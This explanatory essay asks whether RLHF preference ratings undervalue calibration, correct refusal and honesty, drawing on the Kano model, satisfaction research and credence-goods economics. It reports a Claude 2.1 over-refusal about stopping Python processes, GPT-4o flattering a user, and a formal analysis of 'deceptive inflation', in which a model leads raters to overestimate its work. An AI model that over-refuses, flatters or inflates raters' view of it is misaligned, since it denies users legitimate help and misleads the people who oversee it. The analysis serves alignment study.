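# Do human preference ratings undervalue safety properties that users notice only when they are missing?

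## How people's choices between answers train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of its answers. Each judgement, called a preference rating, is one person's choice of the best of two or more answers to the same prompt. A long-standing concern is that these ratings undervalue some properties that matter for safety, because people notice those properties mainly when they fail. Market researchers see the same pattern in customer surveys and describe it with the Kano model.

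A confident wrong answer has a fair chance of beating an accurate but uncertain one when checking the facts takes effort. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's date of birth, telling it to give one only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Suppose a rater who has never heard of Kalai, and has sixty more pairs to judge, must choose between "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July" and "I'm not sure of the exact date, but I believe it is sometime in autumn." The rater can see at a glance that only the first answer gives a date, but checking it takes a search, perhaps a long one. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, point out that annotators look for shortcuts of this kind, and they found that crowdworkers missed more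 factual errors in assertively worded text. If the rater picks the wrong date, the training data records that choice in the same way as a choice of a correct answer.

### From a choice to a score

Most later work builds on the method that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started with GPT-3, which had learned to continue text from the internet, and trained it to imitate good answers that people had written, using about 13,000 prompts. They used preference ratings in the next stage of training.

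The model generates several answers to one prompt, which differ because generation involves chance. A rater then reads them and chooses. The simplest interface shows two answers, but the InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise choices. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is, on a scale of up to eight points, though Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers have commonly reduced this to "A beat B" before training. The training data also leaves out the rater's reason for the choice. The winner is only the better of the answers shown, and all of them may be wrong.

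The developer next fits a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Suppose, with invented scores for the birthday pair, that the confident answer A gets 1.2 and the hedged answer B gets 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)) is about 0.69, so the formula predicts that about 69 raters in 100 choose the confident answer. If the scores were equal, it would predict 50.

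Fitting the reward model runs the same calculation backwards, from choices to scores. If 69 of 100 raters chose A, a score gap of 0.8 in A's favor best explains their choices. Each recorded choice carries a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave it. At a gap of 0.8, the penalty is about 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B. The developer adjusts the reward model to make the total penalty small. Raters rarely judge the same pair a hundred times, so the reward model has to learn features that predict winners across many different pairs (the InstructGPT set covered 33,000 prompts). If answers with exact dates and a confident tone tend to win, the reward model learns to give such answers higher scores.

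The formula predicts a rater's choice using only the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged, so the scale has no zero point and no level at which an answer counts as true or safe. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the reward model as a proxy whose score reflects whatever aspects of an answer the raters were using. Reward models also predict choices imperfectly. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, they correctly predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from about 72 percent of the time, which is roughly how often those raters agreed with each other.

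Raters take no part in the last stage. The model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because unrestrained training finds bad answers that score well. In the invented example, 31 people in 100 preferred the hedged answer, but this stage isn't designed to reproduce that split. The confident answer scores higher, so training pushes the model towards it whenever the question comes up, and only the drift penalty limits that push. As a result, the model can come to habitually give the kind of answer that raters only modestly preferred.

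### Calibration, refusal and honesty

A model is well calibrated when how confident it sounds matches how often it is right. If it says it is "about 70 percent sure" of a hundred answers, roughly seventy of them should be correct. Raters can't see calibration in a single answer or a pair, so they have to guess whether a hedge, or the lack of one, is justified. Hedges can also mislead. OpenAI's written guidance for InstructGPT raters used the question "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" She did not go to jail, so an answer like "It's not totally clear" is bad, and the guidance asks for an answer that rejects the premise.

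A refusal is correct when the request is harmful or the model does not know the answer. Examples are turning down a request to write threatening messages to a former partner and replying "I don't know" to the birthday question. Over-refusal means declining a request that deserved an answer. In a 2023 case that Lambert describes, a user asked Claude 2.1 how to kill all the Python processes on a server, which is ordinary jargon for stopping some programs, and the model apologised and declined to recommend harming the processes. Such refusals have since become less prominent.

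Raters have little trouble spotting a refusal. When Hosking and colleagues had several people check the same answers, agreement on whether an answer refused a reasonable request was 0.94, on a scale where 1 is full agreement, compared with 0.64 for factual errors. Raters can therefore easily mark down an over-refusal, but a correct refusal is harder to reward because it may read the same. To tell the two apart, the rater has to work out whether the request was dangerous or whether the model could have known the answer.

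An honest model does not assert anything its own information contradicts, or mislead in other ways. For example, a model that cannot open a file is dishonest if it invents a summary instead of saying so. Honesty differs from truthfulness, since an honest speaker can be mistaken. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to measure honesty but concluded that they could not, because they had no way to read the model's beliefs and compare them with its statements. They instead measured whether the statements were true. A rater who sees only the text cannot make that comparison either.

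Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user when correction or qualification is needed. It is a failure of honesty that the user may enjoy. In April 2025, after an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o, a user told the model that they felt like both a god and a prophet, and its reply began "That's incredibly powerful."

### Paid raters and users

Paid raters, one of the two groups of people who supply the judgements, follow instructions. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test and gave them detailed written guidance. While they labelled the training data, the guidance put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI reversed the order for the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues write that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that putting them first in training would have required difficult design decisions, which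 they left for later work. Even the final guidance told raters that, outside high-stakes subjects, they should favour an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless.

This makes preference data harder to interpret, because a low weight on truthfulness in a dataset may reflect the instructions raters were given rather than their own preferences.

Users rate answers without written instructions. They choose between two answers inside a product such as ChatGPT, or vote on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site that shows answers from two anonymous models and lets voters declare a tie. They also press thumbs up or thumbs down, though this judges a single answer and so is not strictly a preference rating. A user knows why they asked the question, while a paid rater can only infer this from the prompt. But users often ask because they do not know the answer,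 and they read replies about their own plans and beliefs, so flattery can influence their choices. Lambert lists as unsettled whether the person who wrote the prompt should also rate the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. The question was inspired by John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers.

Neither group now shapes a leading model alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several signals that the company weighs against each other in training: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow that document. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes a similar use of written principles, except that Claude itself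 applies them to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. Other developers use automated graders to score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Cost is one reason for the shift. Lambert puts a single human preference at a dollar or more and an AI judgement at less than a cent. He also says that human data tend to be noisy but not very biased, while AI judgements tend to be biased but not very noisy. The public does not know how much human ratings still count in the newest models.

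### What "undervalue" means

Ratings undervalue a property when they give it too little weight relative to other properties. A property's weight is how far it moves an answer's score when everything else about the answer stays the same. Raters' occasional random mistakes don't change relative weight, because they shrink the influence of every property alike. Suppose a well-placed hedge adds 0.3 to an answer's score. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that answer wins 57 percent of the time against an otherwise equal answer without the hedge. If the hedge should add 1.0, the answer should win 73 percent of the time, and the ratings undervalue the hedge.

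One standard for judging whether ratings undervalue a property is the weight the same people would give it if they knew the facts and the consequences, which can be called the informed standard. The rater who chose 3 July would presumably switch after learning the true date, and the difference between the two choices measures how much the first undervalued the property. This standard assumes that people have a settled preference that information would reveal, which is open to doubt. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often form a preference on the spot or have none, and that "helpful" means informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. When they filtered out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. The assumption seems safe enough for a plain fact such as a birthday, but it is much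 more doubtful for emotional support or political advice.

The other candidate, the social standard, is the property's worth to everyone affected, including people who never see the conversation. OpenAI's guidance for the InstructGPT evaluations leaned toward this standard when it defined harmless answers as ones that avoid damage to people in general, property, the environment and institutions.

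The informed and social standards can disagree. Suppose a user who knows the facts and understands the consequences asks for help secretly tracking a former partner's phone, then gives the refusal a thumbs-down. The rating undervalues nothing by the informed standard, because it is an informed judgement, but by the social standard it gives no weight to the former partner, who has the most at stake. The standards seldom disagree so sharply about calibration, because the person misled by false confidence is usually the user, who would mind being misled. Whether they disagree about honesty depends on the case. A user may knowingly want hollow praise for a poem, which does little harm to anyone, but the same praise for a plan to stop taking prescribed medicine may put others at risk as well as the user.

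## Customer surveys on qualities noticed only when missing

Noriaki Kano, a professor at Tokyo Rika University, developed the Kano model with colleagues between 1979 and 1984. *Kano's Methods for Understanding Customer-defined Quality* (Berger, Blauth and colleagues, 1993) describes how the model works and what American companies learned from using it.

Kano argued that satisfaction does not always rise in proportion to a product's performance. It does for what he called one-dimensional qualities, such as a car's gas mileage. Better mileage pleases drivers, and worse mileage annoys them. Brakes are a must-be quality. Poor brakes upset drivers, but improving them reduces dissatisfaction only until drivers feel neutral, because they expect good brakes. An attractive quality has the opposite pattern. In 1993, a radio antenna that lowered itself into the car body pleased some owners, and nobody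 complained of not having one.

The model has two more classes, indifferent and reverse. A quality is indifferent if customers don't care whether the product has it. Many drivers felt this way about cigarette lighters. A quality is reverse if customers would rather do without it. For example, a travel company might assume that people want events planned for most of every day, then find that they prefer to be left alone.

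Kano took the central idea from the psychologist Frederick Herzberg's 1959 two-factor theory of how people feel about their jobs. Herzberg found that achievement, recognition and growth, which he called "motivators", made people satisfied at work, while salary, working conditions and supervision, which he called "hygiene factors", mostly made them dissatisfied when they were bad. He concluded that removing the causes of dissatisfaction stops employees from being unhappy but doesn't make them satisfied. Kano's must-be qualities correspond to hygiene factors and his attractive qualities to motivators. His one-dimensional qualities have no clear counterpart.

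### Classifying a feature by questionnaire

To find out which class a feature belongs to, a researcher asks each customer how they would feel if the product had the feature, or performed well on it, and how they would feel if it did not. Each question has the same five possible answers: "I like it that way", "It must be that way", "I am neutral", "I can live with it that way" and "I dislike it that way". The researcher then looks up the pair of answers in a table.

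| | Absent: like | Absent: must be | Absent: neutral | Absent: can live with | Absent: dislike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Present: like** | Questionable | Attractive | Attractive | Attractive | One-dimensional |
| **Present: must be** | Reverse | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Must-be |
| **Present: neutral** | Reverse | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Must-be |
| **Present: can live with** | Reverse | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Must-be |
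| **Present: dislike** | Reverse | Reverse | Reverse | Reverse | Questionable |

If a driver answers "It must be that way" about good brakes and "I dislike it that way" about poor ones, the answers meet in the second row and last column of the table, so brakes are a must-be quality for this driver. If the driver had instead answered "I like it that way" about good brakes, the class would be one-dimensional. "Questionable" means that the two answers contradict each other. The researcher repeats this for every customer and usually assigns the feature to the most common class, even if only 43 percent of customers fall into it.

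The same exercise shows why correct refusals are hard to classify. Suppose a survey asks how people would feel if a chatbot refused to help someone secretly track a former partner's phone, and how they would feel if it helped. Many people would presumably answer "must be" to the first question and "dislike" to the second, which makes the refusal a must-be quality. The person who wants to do the tracking would answer "dislike" and "like", which makes the refusal a reverse quality. When answers split like this, Berger and colleagues suggest checking whether the customers form separate groups. That works for holidays, where a company can sell each group its own package, but the former partner may not be a customer.

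Calibration could be either a must-be or a one-dimensional quality, depending on the user. It would be must-be for a user who takes it for granted that a chatbot sounds only as sure as it should be. Another user might like being told "about 70 percent sure" and give the chatbot credit for it, which would make calibration one-dimensional for that user. The Kano model alone cannot show which kind of user is more common.

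Choosing one winning class throws away a lot of information, so Mike Timko of Analog Devices, a chip maker, proposed two scores instead. In the formulas below, A, O, M and I are the numbers of attractive, one-dimensional, must-be and indifferent votes:

Better = (A + O) / (A + O + M + I)

Worse = −(O + M) / (A + O + M + I)

"Better" estimates how much satisfaction a company gains by providing the feature, and "Worse" how much it loses by leaving the feature out. In *Kano Analysis*, Chapman and Callegaro (2022) give realistic numbers from their large survey of smartphone features. About 60 percent of respondents placed a touch screen in the must-be class, 19 percent in one-dimensional, 11 percent in indifferent and 5 percent in attractive. That gives a Better score of 0.26 and a Worse score of −0.83, so including a touch screen adds little satisfaction, but leaving it out loses a great deal.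 Charging without a cable, which 57 percent found attractive, shows the opposite pattern, with scores of 0.73 and −0.12.

Based on such results, Berger and colleagues advise companies to meet every must-be requirement, but to spend further effort on improvements customers will notice, because improving a must-be quality that is already satisfactory gains little. This advice is reasonable for brakes, because engineers can test whether they are good enough without asking customers. A developer who relied only on user satisfaction would have no such test, and would see little reason to improve a must-be quality until users began to complain.

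### Kano surveys of chatbot users

In *User satisfaction with the service quality of ChatGPT*, Young, Lee and Hong (2024) used the questionnaire to survey 200 people and sorted the chatbot's qualities into must-be, one-dimensional and attractive ones. They found that improving attractive qualities strongly influenced satisfaction, while improving must-be qualities influenced it weakly.

This result fits the concern about preference ratings, but it is weaker support than it looks. The study uses a "customer satisfaction coefficient", a name that researchers usually give to scores like Timko's. In those formulas, must-be votes count in the denominator of the Better score but never in the numerator, so a quality that most people call must-be automatically gets a low Better score. If Young and colleagues calculated their coefficient this way, the weak influence of must-be qualities follows largely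 from how they sorted the answers. Showing that people give improvements in these qualities little credit would take a separate measurement, such as satisfaction before and after a change. The finding also concerns must-be qualities as a class and does not establish that calibration, correct refusal or honesty is one of them.

An older Korean survey, *A Study on the Satisfaction and Dissatisfaction in AI Chatbot* (Yang, 2022), raises a different problem. It used the Kano model to classify 14 things that people might want from chatbots before ChatGPT existed. Users treated interaction with the chatbot as a must-be quality, and dissatisfied users tended to leave rather than complain. If users of today's systems behave similarly, some of the most dissatisfied never press thumbs down, and a developer who trains on ratings gets those ratings mainly from users who stayed.

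### Doubts about the questionnaire

Chapman and Callegaro, who worked at Google, doubt that the Kano questionnaire measures anything reliably. They collected answers from 10,638 people about three possible features of their next phone: a touch screen, a higher-resolution camera, and cable-free charging from light and motion.

In one version of the survey, 1,501 people answered the question about cable-free charging twice, a few seconds apart. Of those who first said they expected it, only 39 percent said so again, and 40 percent switched to "like". The switch matters because a feature can be classed as must-be when a person answers "expect" (the same answer as "It must be that way"), but not when they answer "like".

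The figure rests on few people. The percentages imply that only 74 of the 1,501 chose "expect" the first time, and that 29 of them repeated it and 30 switched. Hardly anyone can really have expected a phone that charges itself from light and motion, so many of the 74 had probably misread the question or clicked without much thought. About 83 percent of all 1,501 people gave the same answer twice, mostly because "like" was so popular. Chapman and Callegaro suggest that similar switching would have taken the touch screen out of the must-be class, but they did not repeat the question for the touch screen. People had good reason to expect a touch screen, so the two cases may be quite different.

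Chapman and Callegaro's warning about sample size is better supported. For each of several sample sizes, they drew 1,000 random samples from their data and checked how often a feature fell into its usual class. The touch screen did so in 94 percent of samples of only 10 people. The camera did so in 50 percent of samples of 10, 65 percent of samples of 50 and 85 percent of samples of 200. They therefore recommend at least 200 respondents, and more for surveys that test many features. The camera required larger samples because people disagreed about it: 31 percent of answers classed it as attractive, 24 percent as indifferent, 23 percent as one-dimensional and 16 percent as must-be. A larger sample makes the camera's most common class more stable, but most answers still fall outside that class. The ChatGPT survey had exactly 200 respondents, so it only just meets the recommendation.

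Chapman and Callegaro also object that the five answers overlap. Someone might like a faster charging cable, expect it because Apple often changes its cables, and dislike having to replace the old ones. When Chapman and Callegaro let people tick several answers, those who ticked "like" were less likely to tick "expect". This contradicts scoring schemes that place the five answers on a single scale, with "like" and "expect" next to each other at the favourable end. It is less of a problem for the original table, which treats them as different kinds of answer. In the 1993 compendium, Reinhart Richter of the software company BBN had warned that the answers are for classifying features, not ranking them, and that customers abroad had misunderstood this.

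The wording of the questions can also change the result. Grapentine, a market research consultant who advises against using the Kano model at all, describes a test by Josip Mikulić and Darko Prebežac. When they asked how people would feel if a bank did or did not provide mobile banking, 59 percent of answers classified it as attractive. When they asked about mobile banking that worked very well or very poorly, only 22 percent did. Wording could easily have the same effect in questions about calibration. People might like a chatbot that says how sure it is and not mind one that doesn't, yet strongly dislike one that says it is sure and turns out to be wrong.

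Grapentine is less convincing when he calls it nonsensical to be neutral about having a feature but dislike its absence. In the model, drivers feel this way about brakes, and there is nothing irrational about that. The better question is whether people's satisfaction follows this pattern when they rate things they have used.

### Ratings of real experience

Mittal, Ross and Baldasare (1998), in *The Asymmetric Impact of Negative and Positive Attribute-Level Performance on Overall Satisfaction*, used surveys of 4,517 health-care patients and two groups of car owners, of 9,359 and 13,759 people. Poor performance on an attribute lowered overall satisfaction more than good performance on the same attribute raised it. Poor performance also had a greater effect than good performance on whether people intended to buy again. Each further improvement in performance raised satisfaction less than the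 one before, a pattern called diminishing sensitivity.

An ordinary regression would miss such an asymmetry, because it gives each attribute a single number and assumes that a step down costs exactly as much as a step up earns. The usual remedy is to give each attribute two numbers. Park, Kunev and Bearden (2003), in *A Comprehensive Model of Customer Satisfaction in Electronic Commerce*, set out the equation for a planned study of online shops. In slightly expanded form it is:

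Overall satisfaction = intercept + Σ B1ᵢ × (attribute i better than expected) + Σ B2ᵢ × (attribute i worse than expected)

Each bracket is 1 if its description fits the customer's experience and 0 otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patients who found their doctor's explanations neither good nor bad gave the visit 7.0 out of 10. If good explanations add 0.3 and bad ones subtract 0.9, then B1 is 0.3, B2 is −0.9, and bad explanations lower the rating three times as much as good ones raise it. Researchers differ on which scores count as good or bad. *An Impact Asymmetry Analysis of Small Urban Green Space Attributes*, for example, counts only the lowest score on a five-point scale as bad and only the highest as good.

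Park and colleagues expected the asymmetry because of prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. According to the theory, people judge outcomes against a reference point, often what they are used to, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Slowing a website by ten seconds should therefore annoy its users more than speeding it up by ten seconds pleases them.

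More recently, Bidmon, Elshiewy and colleagues (2020) found diminishing sensitivity by a different method in *What Patients Value in Physicians*. They analysed 84,680 surveys in which German patients rated 7,038 general practitioners on 24 attributes. Because reducing ratings to "good" and "bad" discards information, they instead estimated the percentage change in the overall rating that went with a one percent change in each attribute's rating. A value below 1 means diminishing returns, and a value above 1 means increasing returns.

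Waiting times, modern equipment and privacy in the waiting room had values between 0.46 and 0.59. At 0.5, the step from 3 to 4 on the four-point scale is worth about two thirds as much as the step from 1 to 2. The last improvement therefore still counts, whereas the must-be curve in Kano's diagram goes flat.

Some attributes behave differently. In the German data, the doctor's communication had roughly constant returns, and a pleasant and friendly manner had increasing returns, with a value of 1.26. In a toothpaste example from Sambandam, a market researcher, good performance on whitening teeth had more than twice the effect of bad performance. In *Don't Let Me Down*, a later article for managers, Mittal likewise separates "satisfiers", such as a chocolate on a hotel pillow, from "dissatisfiers", such as a clean bathroom. Mittal puts the harm from failing on dissatisfiers at about twice the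 benefit from doing well on satisfiers.

He also describes a company that filled orders in a week and a half on average, when its customers expected to wait two weeks. Many were still unhappy, because the company rushed some orders through in under two days while others took more than three weeks. After it stopped the rush orders and filled every order in under 12 days, its sales rose by 8.3 percent. Other things may have changed at the company, so this is only an illustration of how a good average can hide the failures that customers care about.

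These studies share a weakness, which is that they correlate two sets of ratings by the same person. A patient who already likes the doctor may rate the waiting room generously (a halo effect), and the regression then overstates how much the waiting room matters. In *Dual Rules for Service Evaluation*, Rolland, Patterson and colleagues (2013) also found that outpatients combined a doctor's qualities differently after good and bad visits. Strengths could make up for weaknesses more easily after a bad visit than after a good one, when the weakest attribute had more influence on the overall rating. If so, the weight of each attribute depends on how the visit went.

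Even so, the asymmetry has much better support than the questionnaire's classes, which are more useful as vocabulary than as measurement. It appears in large samples from different industries, among people describing their own experiences, and does not depend on respondents distinguishing "I like it" from "I expect it". The evidence supports the claim that many qualities reduce satisfaction more when they fail than they increase it when they succeed, but it does not establish that calibration or honesty is one of them.

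These surveys also differ from ratings of a chatbot's answers. Customers can only mark down a failure that they notice. Patients know when they have waited an hour, but they may not find out for months that a diagnosis was wrong. Mittal lists an accurate diagnosis as a dissatisfier and a polite receptionist as a possible satisfier, yet on the day of the visit the patient can judge only the receptionist. None of the 24 statements in the German survey was about whether the diagnosis was right. A confident wrong answer from a chatbot is more like a wrong diagnosis than a long wait, so raters may not notice that accuracy is missing even when it is.

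### Stated wishes and actual ratings

A Kano questionnaire removes this difficulty because the question states the failure. Drivers who are asked "If the brakes are poor, how do you feel?" do not have to discover the fault themselves. Someone asked about a chatbot that makes up dates of birth would very likely answer "I dislike it that way". When rating answers, the same person might still choose one that gives Adam Kalai's birthday as 3 July, because nothing there states that the date is made up.

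Answers to hypothetical questions can bring researchers closer to the informed standard than ratings do, because they can reveal that people object to false confidence even where ratings show no sign of that objection. If people strongly object to a failure when a question describes it, but choose answers that contain it when nobody points it out, researchers have reason to suspect that the ratings undervalue the property. To confirm this, they would have to show the same people the same answers with and without the facts.

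Such surveys don't measure how much of anything else people would give up for a feature. The Kano questionnaire covers one feature at a time, as does the "self-stated importance" questionnaire that companies often send with it, in which respondents rate each feature's importance from 1 to 9. A respondent can give a 9 to good brakes, good mileage and a long warranty alike. A survey of how much chatbot users value honesty, accuracy and helpfulness would have the same limitation, since all three are easy to endorse when respondents don't have to choose among them. Choosing between two answers does force a trade-off, but whether the asymmetry carries over to such comparisons is a separate question.

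People's stated requirements can also conflict with what they do. Robert Blauth and Allan Rubinoff encountered this problem at BBN when they surveyed users of a data analysis program about features for its next release. Some users might call a proposed feature a must-be even though they were already using the program without it, and Blauth and Rubinoff wondered how to interpret such an answer. The same question arises when a regular user of a dishonest chatbot says that honesty is indispensable. The user may be exaggerating, may have no better product to switch to, or may not have noticed the dishonesty.

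The gap between what people say they want and how they rate responses probably differs for calibration, honesty and refusals. Learning the facts may close the gap for calibration, but not where honesty competes with flattery. For refusals, the surveys and ratings may come from people in different positions. Survey respondents usually imagine a stranger making the dangerous request, whereas users who press thumbs down made the request themselves and wanted it granted. Paid raters also judge other people's requests, so their views on refusals may be closer to those of survey respondents than to those of users.

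## Theory of when paired comparisons lose a safety property

Kano's asymmetry does not by itself make preference ratings undervalue anything. If a must-be quality is worth 0 to raters when present and −4 when missing, and an attractive quality is worth 4 when present and 0 when missing, then an answer with either quality is worth 4 more than an otherwise equal answer without it. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore predicts that the answer with the quality will win about 98 percent of the time in both cases, and a reward model trained on these votes will give the two qualities the same weight.

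The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so it cannot distinguish a must-be quality from an attractive one. This does not hurt a developer who wants to pick the best model. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that adding the same amount to the score of every possible answer to a prompt never changes which model scores highest. The choice depends on how much better one answer is than another, and a must-be quality can make as large a difference as an attractive one.

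The starting point does matter for other kinds of feedback. A user judging a single answer might press nothing when a must-be quality is present and thumbs down when it is missing. A developer who counted only the thumbs up would never learn that the quality mattered. Paired comparisons can reveal that it matters, provided that some pairs contain an answer that lacks the quality.

Kano's curve could also matter when both answers have a quality but one has more of it. If satisfaction levels off near the top, raters will care little which of two well-calibrated answers is slightly better calibrated. But giving the improvement a low weight is correct if it really makes little difference to them.

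So ratings undervalue a property only if something else goes wrong. There are four main possible causes: both answers may have the property, raters may be unable to see the failure, a vote does not record how much better the winner was, and the failure may harm someone other than the rater.

### When both answers have the property

If both answers refuse to help someone build a bomb, the rater chooses between them on other grounds, such as tone, so the choice doesn't show how much the rater values refusal. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) makes the same point about sycophancy. Only "mixed pairs", in which one answer agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it, can change the scores of agreeing answers relative to correcting ones. Mixed pairs become scarcer as models improve, because fewer answers fail, but this does not by itself mean that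 the safety property carries less weight.

Having fewer mixed pairs, in which only one answer refuses, makes the estimate of the weight less precise but not systematically lower. Suppose a correct refusal ought to add 1.0 to an answer's score, so that it wins 73 percent of mixed pairs whose answers are otherwise equal. If a dataset has 5,000 such pairs, chance will rarely push the estimated weight below 0.94 or above 1.06. If it has only 100, the refusal should win about 73 of them, but chance could easily make that 64 or 82, which would give estimated weights of about 0.6 or 1.5. The developer may badly misjudge the property, but is about as likely to overvalue it as to undervalue it. Adding a million pairs in which both answers refuse would not change the estimate.

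This result depends on two simplifying assumptions. One is that the reward model fits the votes as closely as possible. In practice, developers often stop training early or penalise large weights to keep the model from memorising chance patterns in the data. These precautions hold a weight near zero when few examples bear on it, so a shortage of mixed pairs can make the model undervalue the safety property.

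The other assumption is that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the choices don't follow it. Raters favour the two sycophantic answers over the two corrections by an average of 0.32, on the same scale as the scores, yet the best-fitting scores are 0.07 lower for the sycophantic answers. The error helps honesty in this case, and there is no general reason why such errors should work against safety.

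A shortage of mixed pairs is also the easiest of the four problems to fix. The developer can write prompts designed to make the model fail, collect some failures, and show them to raters beside good answers.

### When raters cannot see the failure

Collecting more pairs does not help if raters cannot tell a failure from a success. Economists have studied the same difficulty among buyers. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothing, which buyers can judge by inspecting them before they pay, from experience goods, such as wine, which buyers have to consume to judge. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which buyers may be unable to judge even after consuming them.

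*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two meanings of "credence good". In one, buyers can tell how well the product served them but not whether it was what they needed, as with repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides in an unknown city. In the other, buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, as with organic food or tuna caught without harming dolphins. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) observes that customers keep worrying about unnecessary work even after the repair is done and paid for.

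Chatbot answers have qualities of all three kinds. Layout, length and tone are search qualities, since a rater sees them before voting. Whether code runs is an experience quality, and a rater who votes without running the code will miss it. Calibration is closer to a credence quality, because a rater cannot judge it from one case, even after learning the right answer.

A correct answer can mislead too. Chiu and Karni (2020) explain in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* that a customer can usually judge whether a repair solved the problem, but not whether all of it was necessary. If a car runs again, its owner has no reason to suspect that the mechanic replaced a part that still worked. Likewise, a user who gets the right date from a confident chatbot has no reason to suspect that it guessed.

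Raters who can't see a failure vote as if it had not happened. This biases the safety property's estimated weight downward, and a larger dataset makes the estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

Markets offer some evidence of how much this kind of ignorance matters. Chiu and Karni cite a study of the Swiss canton of Ticino, where the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives. This comparison resembles a measurement by the informed standard, with doctors as the informed group. But doctors may also be healthier than their patients, so their knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

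Dulleck and colleagues ran a more controlled test, with 936 participants trading in 16 versions of an artificial market. Sellers knew whether a buyer needed a cheap or an expensive service, but buyers did not. Requiring sellers to provide a service good enough to solve the buyer's problem made a crucial difference to how well the market worked. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before had little effect. Competition lowered prices, but without the requirement sellers still often provided the cheap service to buyers who needed the expensive one.

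If ratings work as reputation did in this experiment, developers cannot rely on them to remove failures that users cannot easily judge. But the parallel is loose, because the sellers knew the truth and made money by exploiting it, whereas a chatbot can learn a confident tone from raters even if it cannot detect which of its answers are wrong.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) formally analyses RLHF when raters see only part of what happened. Training then favours behaviour that looks good to the raters, which may differ from what is good. The paper proves that, where the two differ, a model that does best by the raters' view must show at least one of two faults compared with a truly best model. In "deceptive inflation", the model leads raters to overestimate it more, which raises its training score. In "overjustification", it sacrifices some real quality to make its good work more visible.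 A chatbot that leaves out its doubts would be an example of the first, and one that pads a good short answer with reassuring detail would be an example of the second. The theorem concerns fully optimised models and does not estimate how often either fault occurs.

### When the vote leaves out the size of the difference

Even a rater who sees every failure can record only which answer won, not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem with two models and three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, each worth 0.2. Model B wins two votes to one, although its improvements total only 0.4.

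They prove that no training method can reliably correct for this if votes are its only data. For example, two developers might agree about which answer is better on every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most, because one cares mainly about medicine and the other about style. Their raters would cast identical votes, so any training method would choose the same model for both developers, and that model would be wrong for one of them.

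The conflict arises only if training has to worsen a model's answers to some prompts to improve its answers to others. If the model could give the best answer to every prompt, nobody would need to know which prompts mattered most. But these trade-offs do occur. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a training run, and the model ended up fitting the raters' preferences worse than at the start on 27 of them, even though its overall fit improved.

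The Bradley-Terry model infers a larger gap between two answers when raters choose one over the other more often. This measures strength of preference when preferences are mild but not when they are strong, because the frequency of a choice reflects how much raters agree rather than how much is at stake. Nearly everyone will choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with it, and nearly everyone will choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice. Both win close to 100 percent of the time, so the model gives them about equal importance.

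Economists call a ranking ordinal and a measure of size cardinal. To get cardinal feedback, Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, which took raters roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than just voting for the better answer.

In the paper's most direct test, labellers chose between two simple models that differed on only three prompts. A method that used the payment figures picked the model that the labeller preferred (or liked equally) in 90 percent of 401 cases, while a method that used votes alone did so in 83 percent. The difference came from the 48 cases in which the methods disagreed. In those cases, the method using payment figures was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the method using votes.

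Training a full language model on the payment figures gave a similar but weaker result. The model did about 4 percentage points better when Whitfill and Slocum weighted each held-out comparison by what raters would pay. It did 11 points worse on comparisons that depended on style, as the method is meant to give up some performance on style to do better on the comparisons raters would pay more for.

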